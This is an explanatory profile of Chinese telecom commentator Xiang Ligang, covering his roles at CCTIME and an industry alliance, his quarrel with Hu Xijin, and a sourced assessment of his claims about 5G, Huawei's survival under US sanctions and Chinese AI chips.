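# Xiang Ligang: Chinese telecom analyst and commentator on Huawei, chips and AI

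## Who is Xiang Ligang, and what are CCTIME and the Information Consumption Alliance?

Xiang Ligang (项立刚) is a Chinese telecom analyst who comments on Huawei, 5G mobile networks and American efforts to keep China from getting advanced chips. Readers outside China are most likely to come across him in the English pages of China Daily and Global Times. He is also associated with CCTIME (飞象网), a Chinese telecom news site, and heads a body that China Daily has called the Information Consumption Alliance (信息消费联盟).

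Reporters tend to quote Xiang in support of a view they have just attributed to "industry insiders". In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, played down American chip restrictions in a front-page interview with People's Daily. *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025), China Daily's account of the interview, opened with the view of "industry insiders" that the restrictions were speeding up Chinese technology, and Xiang was the only person it then quoted to that effect. A September 2019 story on Huawei's 5G orders by China Services Info, a China Daily website, similarly reported that "industry insiders" took the orders as a sign of foreign confidence in the company, then quoted Xiang. Part of his value to reporters is probably that he has a title and will state an article's thesis in a sentence or two under his own name.

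Both newspapers are state media, owned by the Chinese state or the Communist Party. Macao News calls China Daily a "state news outlet" and cites an editorial in which the paper told the United States to stop "whining" about being a victim of global trade. Quartz's *Global Times editor Hu Xijin on US-China relations, press freedom in China* ranks Global Times among the country's most influential state newspapers and describes its outlook under Hu, who became editor-in-chief in 2005, as "hyper-nationalistic". People quoted in the two papers may still be right, but the editors who choose whom to quote on American sanctions work for a party to the dispute.

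On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which names organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*, treats that date as the start of the company's turn to Chinese-made chips. Washington went further on 15 September 2020, cutting Huawei off from every supplier whose products contained American technology, according to Global Times' *Huawei executive discusses 6G plans, as US chip ban reaches one year* (2021). CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the listing of Huawei and its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, as an attempt to stop the two from designing and making chips more advanced than the 10-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes).

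The broader export controls apply to Chinese buyers in general. The Biden administration first imposed them on chips in 2022 and, according to Fortune (2025), tightened them several times as companies found ways to make less powerful chips. The rules limit chip performance, and the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Nvidia's H200 AI chip exceeds the permitted processing power about ninefold. In May 2025 the Commerce Department went further with guidance that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules. China Daily asked Xiang about that too, and he predicted that the effort would fail.

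### His career and CCTIME

The English-language press has printed very little about how Xiang came to this work. Ma (2019), in *Signal is clear, 5G is here*, called him "a keen observer of the telecom sector for nearly two decades", which would mean he started around 2000. "Observer" could equally describe a journalist or a consultant, and newspapers that introduce him don't mention his education or earlier employers.

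The industry he observed changed greatly in that time. When Huawei decided to set up a mobile phone department in 2003, China was still on 2G networks, and the few people who could browse the internet on a phone waited at least five seconds for a page to open. By 2019, Ma wrote, Huawei was the world's second-largest smartphone maker, and its 5G handsets could download a one-gigabyte film in seconds. China had 854 million internet users, more than 99 per cent of whom went online by smartphone. It had made 1.8 billion smartphones the previous year, about nine in ten of the world's total. Xiang attributed the changes to the telecom companies' "consistent and heavy input into research and development".

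China began its 5G era in June 2019, a month after the US put Huawei on its Entity List. From then on, foreign-policy reporters also wanted to write about Chinese networks and handsets, Xiang's specialty, which contributed to his later prominence.

CCTIME also serves the telecom industry. China Daily and Global Times don't mention the site when they introduce Xiang, so their readers don't learn of his connection to it, or who owns it, who reads it or how it makes money. The omission is small, but readers weighing his opinion of Huawei might want to know that he is connected to a telecom publication.

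Xiang also writes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Newspapers can pick up posts there quickly. Ma (2020), in *Experts optimistic Huawei can face storm*, reported a Weibo post about a "Tashan Project", under which Huawei would work with domestic companies to build a chip production line without American technology. Huawei did not confirm it, and people familiar with the matter told China Daily only that the company was seriously considering such a step.

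### One alliance or two?

Xiang is most often identified as "director-general" of an organisation that has had two names. In 2019 and 2020, Ma called it the Information Consumption Alliance. "Information consumption" is a Chinese policy term for spending on digital devices and services. By 2025, Ma was calling it the Zhongguancun Modern Information Consumer Application Industry Technology Alliance, and China Daily used the same name that July in a report on chips and tariffs.

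The two names very probably refer to one body. Xiang holds the same post in both, and Ma, who used both names, described each as "a telecom industry association". The long name contains the main elements of the short one. In October 2021 Global Times called the Information Consumption Alliance "Beijing-based", and Zhongguancun is a technology district in north-west Beijing. The simplest reading is that the long name is the formal one and the short name is a contraction. Xiang could have moved from one alliance to a similar one between 2021 and 2025, and only a registration record or a statement from the Alliance would rule that out, but nothing in the coverage suggests that he did.

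The newspapers' short description of the Alliance doesn't give its founding date or legal status, or name any of its members. The missing member list matters most, because an industry association normally speaks for the companies that belong to it, and without the list nobody can tell whether those include Huawei or its competitors.

It is also unclear what a director-general does there, and China Daily uses the title without explaining it. In English the title suggests the full-time head of a large international organisation. Chinese ministries also use it in English for department heads, so a foreign reader could easily mistake Xiang for a government official. In an association it might mean the chair of a council, which can be an honorary position, or the person who runs the office day to day.

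### How the newspapers introduce him

| Date | Source | Introduction | Subject of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Ma | Director-general, Information Consumption Alliance; long-time observer of the sector | The start of 5G in China |
| September 2019 | China Services Info | Director-general, Information Consumption Alliance | Huawei's 5G orders |
| August 2020 | Ma | Director-general, Information Consumption Alliance | New American restrictions on Huawei |
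| September 2021 | Global Times | "Independent tech analyst" | Huawei's 6G plans after a year of the chip ban |
| October 2021 | Global Times | Director-general, "Beijing-based" Information Consumption Alliance | Huawei's new business units |
| May 2025 | China Daily | Director-general, Zhongguancun alliance (long name) | American guidance on Huawei's AI chips |
| June 2025 | Ma | Director-general, Zhongguancun alliance (long name) | Ren Zhengfei's interview |
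| July 2025 | China Daily | Director-general, Zhongguancun alliance (long name) | Chips and tariffs |

China Daily consistently identifies Xiang by his position and organisation, usually with a short description of the organisation. The description is needed because neither version of the Alliance's name mentions telecoms. Readers learn from this that Xiang has standing in the industry and may share its interests, but not that he is a regular commentator with a Weibo account and a link to a news site. They may well assume that he is giving the Alliance's considered position, though the quotations don't indicate whether he speaks for it or only for himself.

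Global Times has described him less consistently. In September 2021 it called him an "independent tech analyst" and didn't mention the Alliance, then mentioned it again about a month later. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can lead an association and still give his own opinions to the press. But readers may trust them to different degrees, since "independent" suggests that he has no stake in the companies he discusses. In the September report, Xiang said the American ban had hurt Huawei "to some extent" but not fundamentally. A reader who knew that he also led a telecom industry association would have had a reason to ask who its members were.

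## How did he become known as a commentator on 5G and Huawei?

Foreign media began covering Xiang's specialty because of what 5G, the fifth generation of mobile network technology, is meant to do. Huawei's slide presentation *搶占5G先機，加速行業智能* (roughly "Seize the 5G opportunity, speed up smart industry") compares 5G's design targets with those of 4G. The targets are a peak speed of 10 gigabits per second, ten times that of 4G; a radio-link delay of one millisecond, down from ten; and a million connected devices per square kilometre, a hundred times as many. Phone users would mostly notice the speed. The shorter delay matters more for driverless cars and drones, and the extra connections for factories and cities full of sensors.

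When a country's factories and transport run on a 5G network, its government cares who built it. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, and American officials argued that Beijing could use that equipment to spy on other countries or disrupt their networks, which Huawei denied. The US Justice Department also charged the company with stealing trade secrets from the mobile operator T-Mobile. Koetse reported in *The Huawei Case Sparks Anti-American, "Support Huawei" Sentiments on Weibo* that the charges set off a wave of anti-American posts, and that one commenter compared the affair to a second Cold War. Xiang therefore had a large potential audience in China for his views on Huawei, and state newspapers had a reason to seek his comments.

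### His forecasts

5G spread quickly in China, as early optimists had predicted, but operators carried more traffic without earning more from it. Huawei had predicted in its slides that 5G would reach 500 million users three years after launch, compared with six years for 4G and nine for 3G. In a report on a June 2025 industry congress in Shanghai, Qian (2025) quoted the chair of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, as saying that more than half of China's mobile connections were 5G. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told the congress that the industry had stopped growing after nearly 40 years of fast development. Qian warned that weak returns on 5G could dampen the industry's enthusiasm for 6G.

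Xiang's comments on 5G in the English-language papers were mostly general praise for Huawei and for Chinese research spending, which is hard to check against events. He was more precise about 6G, telling Global Times in September 2021 that countries would discuss their vision for it in 2023 and settle the standards by about 2028.

The first date was right, as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates mobile standards, agreed on a framework for 6G in 2023. The second date is still two years away. Neither forecast was especially bold. Standards bodies plan their work years ahead, and Xu had just written that Huawei aimed to launch 6G products around 2030, which would require standards a year or two earlier.

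His prediction that countries would cooperate more on 6G than they had on 5G was riskier. He reasoned that the split over 5G had caused practical trouble, such as uneven telecom services that made pandemic controls harder to run, and that governments would take this as a warning. Fu Liang, another telecom analyst whom Global Times interviewed for the same article, thought worse political tensions could leave the world with two sets of 6G standards, at extra cost to everyone. The 2023 framework slightly supports Xiang's prediction. But governments had disagreed about whose 5G equipment was safe to buy, and they can agree on what 6G should do without settling that dispute.

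### Would sanctions destroy Huawei?

Xiang's best-known argument is that Huawei would survive American sanctions. He made it to China Daily in August 2020, just after Washington had widened its restrictions on selling chips to the company. The head of the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented 95 per cent of the American industry, complained that the administration had suddenly dropped a narrower approach. Ma described the new rules as Washington's "final card".

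Xiang replied that Huawei had time. The company had raised research spending by 29.8 per cent in 2019, to 131.7 billion yuan (about $19 billion), and its component inventories had grown by 73.4 per cent. Analysts estimated that its stock of processors for smartphones and 5G base stations would last until at least early 2021, and some thought until the end of that year. Xiang said this "time window" gave Huawei "some wiggle room". He said the disruption might be profound, but thought it unlikely to threaten the company's existence.

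A stockpile only postpones a shortage, so the argument depended on what Huawei could do before the parts ran out. Other experts in Ma's article hoped that the US government would relent. The American chip designer Qualcomm was lobbying against the restrictions, which it said cost it a market worth up to $8 billion a year, and Boston Consulting Group had warned that a complete break in the chip trade, with Chinese retaliation, could cost American companies 37 per cent of their annual sales. Some experts therefore expected the government to let Qualcomm and others resume sales to Huawei after the November election. Xiang, at least in the remarks Ma printed, relied on Huawei's own resources, which made his argument stronger because it did not depend on a change in US policy.

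He returned to the subject in September 2021, a year after the chip cut-off took effect, saying the ban had hurt Huawei but "has not been able to hurt it fundamentally". This time he attributed Huawei's resilience to sales in China's huge home market, which had let the company keep its capital, staff and research capacity. Global Times supported the same view with figures, reporting that Huawei's revenue in the first half of 2021 had fallen 29 per cent from a year earlier, but net profit had "increased 9.8 percent", after growth of 9.2 per cent the year before.

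The profit figures are very probably a mistake. The 9.8 and 9.2 per cent are much more likely to be profit margins, meaning net profit as a share of revenue, than growth rates. If profit had grown by 9.8 per cent while revenue fell by 29 per cent, Huawei's margin would have risen by more than half during the worst supply crisis in its history. Ma's article gives revenue for the first half of 2020 as 454 billion yuan, and the remaining figures can be calculated from that.

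| | First half of 2020 | First half of 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 454 billion yuan | about 322 billion yuan | down 29% |
| Net profit margin | 9.2% | 9.8% | up 0.6 points |
| Net profit | about 41.8 billion yuan | about 31.6 billion yuan | down 24% |

On this reading, Huawei's profit margin rose slightly, but its profit fell by about a quarter, or some 10 billion yuan. Global Times reported the fall in profit as a rise. Huawei's revenue for the six months was down by about 132 billion yuan, as much as the company had spent on research in the whole of 2019.

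The newspaper made the error, and Xiang's quoted remarks don't mention profit. The corrected figures still fit his claim that Huawei would survive, since a company that earns more than 30 billion yuan in half a year is not close to collapse, but they fit less well with the article's phrase "flesh wound". September 2021 was also early to judge. If the longer estimates of its stockpile were right, Huawei was still using parts it had bought before the ban, so the worst might have been to come.

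Later results support him better. Huawei's revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan, according to *华为2025年营收8809亿元* (Wen 闻, 2026). That averages about 440 billion per half-year, over a third more than in the first half of 2021 and about 3 per cent less than in the first half of 2020. The comparison is rough, because sales vary between the halves of a year and revenue does not measure profit, but it rules out the idea that sanctions finished Huawei.

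"Not fundamentally" is harder to test because Xiang never said what fundamental harm would look like. If he meant that Huawei would stay in business and keep a large income, he was right. But its revenue in 2025 was slightly below its pace of five years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. Huawei had raised its research spending by almost 30 per cent in 2019, so this is a serious loss of growth, though nobody can say how much of that growth it would have achieved without the sanctions. Xiang has also argued that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, but that is a separate claim that cannot be tested with revenue figures.

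### On Weibo

Xiang had drawn attention on Weibo before the Entity List made Huawei daily news. On 18 August 2018 he started a heated argument by posting that "those who don't watch Xinwen Lianbo are generally low-quality people". Xinwen Lianbo is the state broadcaster's evening news. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, describes the programme as a political ritual with little relevance to viewers. It identified Xiang as chief executive of CCTIME.

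Xiang still comments on Huawei. In July 2026 he publicly urged China's national academies of sciences and engineering to consider He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, for membership. She had just published an updated paper on chip design. Xiang wrote that electing her would be an honour for the academies and would show that they chose their members fairly. He promised to press the case with classmates and friends who were already members. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 put the proposal in the headline of its report, *韬定律论文更新！项立刚：建议提名华为半导体总裁何庭波为中国双院院士* (2026), which called him a well-known industry observer and apparently appeared within hours of his post.

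Support for Huawei is popular on Weibo, so an analyst who defends the company can find a ready audience there. Criticising it can bring a backlash. Borak's *Dissing Huawei on Chinese social media is a bad idea* gives the example of Luo Yufeng, an internet celebrity known as Sister Feng, who angered users with a post about Huawei and was banned from buying phones at a large retailer. Zhang, Yu and Jian (张, 余, 简, 2025) studied this kind of "technological nationalism" on the Chinese internet in *当前技术民族主义网络传播的话语表征、社会影响与价值引领*. They concluded that it can unite the public and encourage research, but that it also polarises opinion and can damage China's policy of openness and its image abroad.

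The best evidence of the size of Xiang's audience comes from a critic, Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times. Hu calls him a "big V", the Chinese term for a verified account with a large following, but gives no number. He also complains that Xiang influences people and regularly puts pressure on public debate. Hu might be exaggerating, since this was his justification for writing about Xiang twice in three days.

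### The quarrel with Hu Xijin

The two men fell out in public in September 2026 over lawyers. Xiang had written that foreign influence had left China's legal profession "infiltrated" and as full of holes as a sieve. He proposed that only five universities should be allowed to hire some people for comparative law, and that nobody who had returned from abroad should teach other law courses. In *胡锡进：希望项立刚对通信专家的人设负责，接下来有所克制和反思*, Hu (胡, 2026) writes that Xiang had also attacked the profession in February and called for a "clean-up" of it.

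Hu answered that the Communist Party leads all lawmaking in China, so it made no sense to call the system captured. China had borrowed basic property and contract concepts from German and French law and adapted them to its own needs, often with the help of scholars who had studied abroad. It also needed more people who knew foreign law, because other countries were bringing more trade cases and sanctions against it. Hu cited a 2023 policy document from the central leadership that called for urgently training such specialists. This was his strongest point, because Xiang presents himself as a defender of the state and the document put him at odds with state policy.

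Xiang replied in another post, mainly arguing that law is part of ideology and enforces ideology. In his response, *胡锡进：项立刚既不懂法律，也不了解中国社会不断前进的脉络* (2026), Hu agreed that Chinese law contains an ideology but denied that it is only ideology. He wrote that traffic rules, compensation for broken contracts and standards of evidence are mostly neutral tools for running a society, and that by Xiang's logic any exchange with foreign lawyers would become an ideological battle.

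Hu also questioned Xiang's motives, accusing him of picking out scandals that were already popular online and blaming the entire profession for them to gain traffic and applause in his own comment section. He described Xiang's followers as a "cocoon" in which Xiang could do as he liked. Hu quotes enough to establish what Xiang proposed, but he can't know Xiang's motives, and he is himself a commentator who depends on an online audience. The picture of a leader with passive followers may also be too simple. Brown University's *Hug fans or follow celebrities?* summarises a study of millions of Weibo posts, which found that fan networks do more than celebrities to fuel nationalism on the platform.

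Though scornful, Hu asked only that Xiang show restraint and reflect. He wrote that society could tolerate Xiang and his cocoon as long as they did not sway public policy. The authorities have been less tolerant of some other outspoken patriots. TechCentral's *China bans nationalist blogger who railed against Lenovo* (2022) reported that in August 2022 they blocked the social media accounts of Sima Nan, a blogger with more than 3.1 million Weibo followers who had campaigned against the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Xiang had no known part in that campaign, but the case shows that patriotism and a large following do not protect a Weibo account.

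### Is he a nationalist?

TechCentral called Sima a "nationalist", and a foreign reader might use the word for Xiang as well. Hu wrote that he did not want to label Xiang politically, and criticised him for turning everything into a question of ideology. The main evidence for calling Xiang a nationalist is his posts about law, in which he wanted to keep foreign-trained teachers out of most law courses. His defence of Huawei is weaker evidence, since telecom analysts in many countries think well of their own country's leading company.

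Hu is not a liberal critic either, and in his reply to Xiang he stressed his own opposition to Western ideological infiltration. The two men disagree about how much foreign learning a strong China can safely use. Hu says Xiang advertises himself as a man of firm political convictions, but in his first headline Hu asked him to live up to his public image as a telecom expert.

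## What does he say about chips and AI, and does the evidence support it?

Xiang came to AI through Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips as well as network equipment. According to CSIS, American officials' concern about Huawei similarly spread from 5G networks to the design and manufacture of chips, partly because they thought the company might use American technology to get around the export controls. AI chips became a subject for analysts who covered Huawei, and China Daily repeatedly asked Xiang about them. His comments there are mostly about the chips and the trade in them, with little on the AI models that run on them.

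### What he said, from January 2025 to February 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a plan to give 18 close allies unrestricted access to AI chips and to make most other countries apply for licences. *Experts pan latest US export controls* (Fan, 2025) quoted Xiang's prediction that the plan would "motivate Chinese companies" to spend more on research and achieve their own breakthroughs. Xiang added that American attempts to contain Chinese AI would fail in the long term and backfire.

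The plan didn't last long enough to test what Xiang had said about it. By mid-May Global Times was writing about a replacement, and the Commerce Department had issued worldwide guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips. Xiang told China Daily that Washington was trying everything to contain Chinese technology and was doomed to fail. He said earlier restrictions had "ironically catalyzed China's progress in chips" and the new guidance would help Huawei "emerge stronger".

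China Daily put his forecast in the headline and credited it to "experts", but of the three it quoted, only Xiang said outright that the policy would fail. The first version, *US move to curb Chinese tech 'doomed to fail', experts say* (Ma, 2025), quoted one other person, Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Wei made a different point, that pressure from abroad made self-reliance more necessary. The next day's longer version, *Experts* (Ma, 2025), added He Hui, semiconductor research director at the British research firm Omdia. She expected the guidance to speed up China's efforts to build supply chains without American technology. She also doubted that Washington could do much to enforce it, since most of the Chinese companies using Huawei's AI chips were already on its blacklist.

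In June he told the paper that Huawei's achievements showed the restrictions were accelerating China's progress. The paper quoted him as saying that the country's chip industry, "tempered by years of US sanctions, now boasts stronger prowess". In May the same reporter had used almost the same words, without quotation marks, to summarise what "experts" thought. Either the May summary was mostly Xiang's opinion, or the reporter supplied some of the English wording of the June quotation.

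A month later Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, said it would resume selling its H20 chip in China. *Nvidia to resume sale of H20 chips to China* (Ma, 2025) quotes Xiang calling this "a win-win result" for Nvidia and for the Chinese companies that wanted the chip. He said China was the world's largest semiconductor market and no company could afford to give it up.

Xiang made his boldest claim in October 2025, after China tightened its export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need. He wrote on social media that the new rules suggested China had "mostly resolved its semiconductor equipment bottleneck". He called himself an optimist and said that even he hadn't expected it so soon. The quotation comes from Asia Business Daily's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Signal New Phase in 'Chip War'*, a Korean newspaper article translated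 into English with the help of AI software, so the exact wording may not be his.

He was more measured in a February 2026 article on the website of the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international organisation. He said Nvidia's dominance depended on both its chips and CUDA, the software platform developers have used for about 20 years to program them. In his view, Ascend chips could technically rival some of Nvidia's but lacked CUDA's "universal adaptability" for large language models. But he thought that "geopolitical uncertainty" was moving users to Chinese chips, and that developers were building software to make the switch easier.

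None of these remarks concerns AI safety or how governments should regulate AI.

Together, Xiang's remarks make a three-part argument, and each part could be true even if the next is false. He argues that the US controls lead Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, that Chinese manufacturers can supply chips good enough to use, and that the extra customers and research help those manufacturers catch up sooner than they would have without the controls.

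### Did the controls send buyers to Chinese chips?

Chinese buyers have certainly moved away from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 per cent, from 95 per cent at the start of the Biden administration. Huang was arguing against the export controls at the time, so he had a reason to stress the loss. The market research company IDC put Nvidia's share higher, at about 62 per cent for the first half of 2025, and the share of Chinese chips at about 35 per cent. That is still a large rise for Chinese suppliers, since by Huang's figures all of Nvidia's competitors together had held only 5 per cent a few years earlier.

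American policy explains much of this, since a company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has to buy something else. But since the summer of 2025 the Chinese government has also been discouraging purchases from Nvidia. About two weeks after Xiang welcomed the return of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports as "backdoor safety risks" in that chip. A few days later China Daily, which had printed "win-win", ran a comment article, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), that presented the sales as an American attempt to stop Ascend.

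In September the regulator went further and asked ByteDance, Baidu and other leading technology companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025). The pressure seems to have had an effect. A survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies found that Nvidia's products were still popular but that its market share would probably shrink, partly because the H20, which Beijing had urged companies not to use, was becoming harder to find (Fortune, 2026).

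Xiang therefore misjudged the H20, or at least how his own government would see it. The remark is also hard to reconcile with his others. If restrictions on Nvidia make Huawei stronger, lifting them should help Huawei's main competitor, and he did not name Huawei among the winners. He could answer that buyers want the best chip now even though the country wants its own industry later, but Beijing evidently gave more weight to the industry.

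*Back to the Future*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes the same conflict in American policy. The Trump administration wanted to keep China dependent on American AI technology by selling it H20s, and Rhodium thought this was incompatible with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. After Washington eased its restriction and Beijing discouraged the purchases, American controls alone could no longer explain why buyers were switching. Xiang's phrase from February 2026, "geopolitical uncertainty", is more accurate here than his earlier statements because it covers what both governments did.

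### Are Chinese chips good enough, and are there enough of them?

Chinese AI chips are working products with paying customers. According to the World Internet Conference article, at least nine Chinese companies have each received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba have each reached several hundred thousand. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller manufacturer, had delivered 52,000 chips to 290 customers by mid-2025, an average of about 180 each. iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, says it trained its reasoning model Spark X1, a demanding task, entirely on Chinese hardware.

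Huang told Bloomberg that Huawei's technology now competed with Nvidia's high-end products. Ren Zhengfei disagreed in the June 2025 interview that Ma summarised. "The US overstates our achievements," he said, and put Huawei "one generation behind in single-chip performance". A strong Huawei helped Huang's case for looser controls, while Ren was answering American warnings about his chips and had reason to sound unthreatening. They were also talking about slightly different things. Ren was describing single chips, while Huang's examples included a cluster, which links many chips together and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

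Ren was also relaxed about software, where he saw "no shackles" on what China could do. Xiang's comments on CUDA eight months later were less cheerful, and later reporting supports them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, found that switching to domestic chips takes Chinese developers engineering time because they have to adapt their models. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new graduates that the goal of its computing business was to become Nvidia, and that fast technical change might weaken the advantage CUDA gives. Guo's caution is fair, whereas Xiang had said in February that this advantage was already eroding.

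The quantity of chips is a bigger problem for his argument than their quality. SMIC makes Huawei's most advanced designs on older lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits on silicon) from the Dutch company ASML. American Affairs reports that SMIC is pushing these machines beyond their intended capabilities, and that yields (the share of chips that work) are often low and inconsistent.

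That is hard to reconcile with Xiang's claim that China had mostly solved its equipment problem. His evidence was indirect. The new Chinese rules called for case-by-case review of exports of rare earths used to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, and he inferred that China no longer feared losing foreign equipment. But China mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and refines more than 80 per cent, so it can pressure foreign chipmakers and ASML whether or not it still needs ASML's machines. Xiang also says that American export controls push their targets to manage without the supplier. If he is right, the Chinese controls, which he welcomed, should push foreign companies to find their rare earths elsewhere.

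Memory is even scarcer. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, calls HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. It estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic HBM supply that year would raise that figure only to about 11 per cent.

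Epoch AI also gives figures for Nvidia's lead in memory supply and in computing power per gigabyte. Their product is a rough estimate of the total gap in computing power.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced (the two multiplied) | roughly 200 times | roughly 100 times |

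On these projections, Huawei gains ground on Nvidia in total output, mostly because Chinese factories learn to make more memory. That is the sort of progress Xiang has in mind. But Huawei's individual chips fall further behind Nvidia's, and Nvidia's total output is still a hundred times larger. That figure covers Nvidia's worldwide production, so Huawei can still lead the domestic suppliers in China.

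The Council on Foreign Relations reaches a similar conclusion about individual chips. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the time, and it expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The Council wants the controls to stay, and its forecast relies on both companies' published plans, which may be delayed. But companies seldom understate what they hope to make, so Huawei's plans probably don't make its future chips look weaker than it expects.

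*Western chip giants could hit their limits* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, in a rare public appearance, argued that Nvidia and other Western companies were approaching physical limits they couldn't overcome, and presented Huawei's alternative. Epoch AI describes a technology called LogicFolding as the company's long-term bet. If it works, the forecasts above will be too pessimistic, but Xiang's claims were about progress that had already happened.

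### Would China have caught up more slowly without the controls?

Many people outside the Chinese state press share Xiang's belief that the controls spurred China on. Rhodium says the 2022 restrictions "turbocharged" the country's self-reliance drive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the rules may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of computing power learn to use it more efficiently. Huawei's chairman thanked the US government in 2026 for enabling China's chip industry "to truly grow", Udinmwen reported. But Huawei is a special case. The controls hurt it badly but also kept its strongest foreign competitor out of part of its home market, and American Affairs notes that other Chinese chip companies are wary of its growing dominance.

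CSIS points out that semiconductor self-sufficiency was already a top industrial policy in China before the 2019 controls on Huawei, although it regards those controls, and the April 2018 controls on the telecom company ZTE, as a landmark for Chinese security officials. Some of the progress since then would have come without the controls, but nobody can determine how much.

Huawei's research budget is a partial test of Xiang's January 2025 claim that controls make companies invest more. Ren put the budget at 180 billion yuan a year, including 60 billion for theoretical research. It has grown by about 5 or 6 per cent a year from 131.7 billion in 2019, well below the rise of almost 30 per cent in 2019, the year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. But Huawei's revenue hardly grew after 2020, so research now takes a larger share of it. These figures are consistent with Xiang's claim,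 but they are equally consistent with the possibility that Huawei would have spent more on research if it had been allowed to keep growing.

Xiang could find better support in China's AI models, especially R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, five days after China Daily printed his prediction of breakthroughs. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how R1 made observers around the world rethink the competition. The Biden plan he was discussing was only a week old when R1 came out, so it can't have caused it, but the earlier controls might have helped in the way Brookings suggests.

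However, good models are weak evidence that China's chips are good. In 2025 iFlytek advertised Spark X1 as the industry's only large language model trained entirely on Chinese computing infrastructure, which implies that its competitors were still using foreign hardware. In *US Chip Export Controls and China’s AI*, Miller (2025) sensibly judges the controls separately on China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. He says the controls are meant to slow China's chip industry and preserve the American lead in computing power. DeepSeek showed how good Chinese models could be, but the US has kept its lead in computing power, and Huawei's shortage of memory and modern equipment suggests that the controls are part of the reason.

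"Doomed to fail" is therefore too strong for what has happened so far, though Xiang set no date, so the prediction could still come true. His weaker claim, that the restrictions "catalyzed" Chinese progress, is easier to defend. China probably has more AI chip companies with more customers than it would if everyone could have kept buying from Nvidia. But an industry can grow quickly and still fall further behind the leader, as Huawei appears to be doing at the top end.

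The people affected by the controls don't seem to regard them as a favour. Asia Society reported from the 2026 conference that export controls and blacklisting had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance, and that the goodwill gesture its contacts most often wanted from Washington was to take companies off the list. They might be wrong about the national interest, or thinking only of their own businesses, since a stronger domestic supplier in 2030 does little for a company that needs computing power this year.
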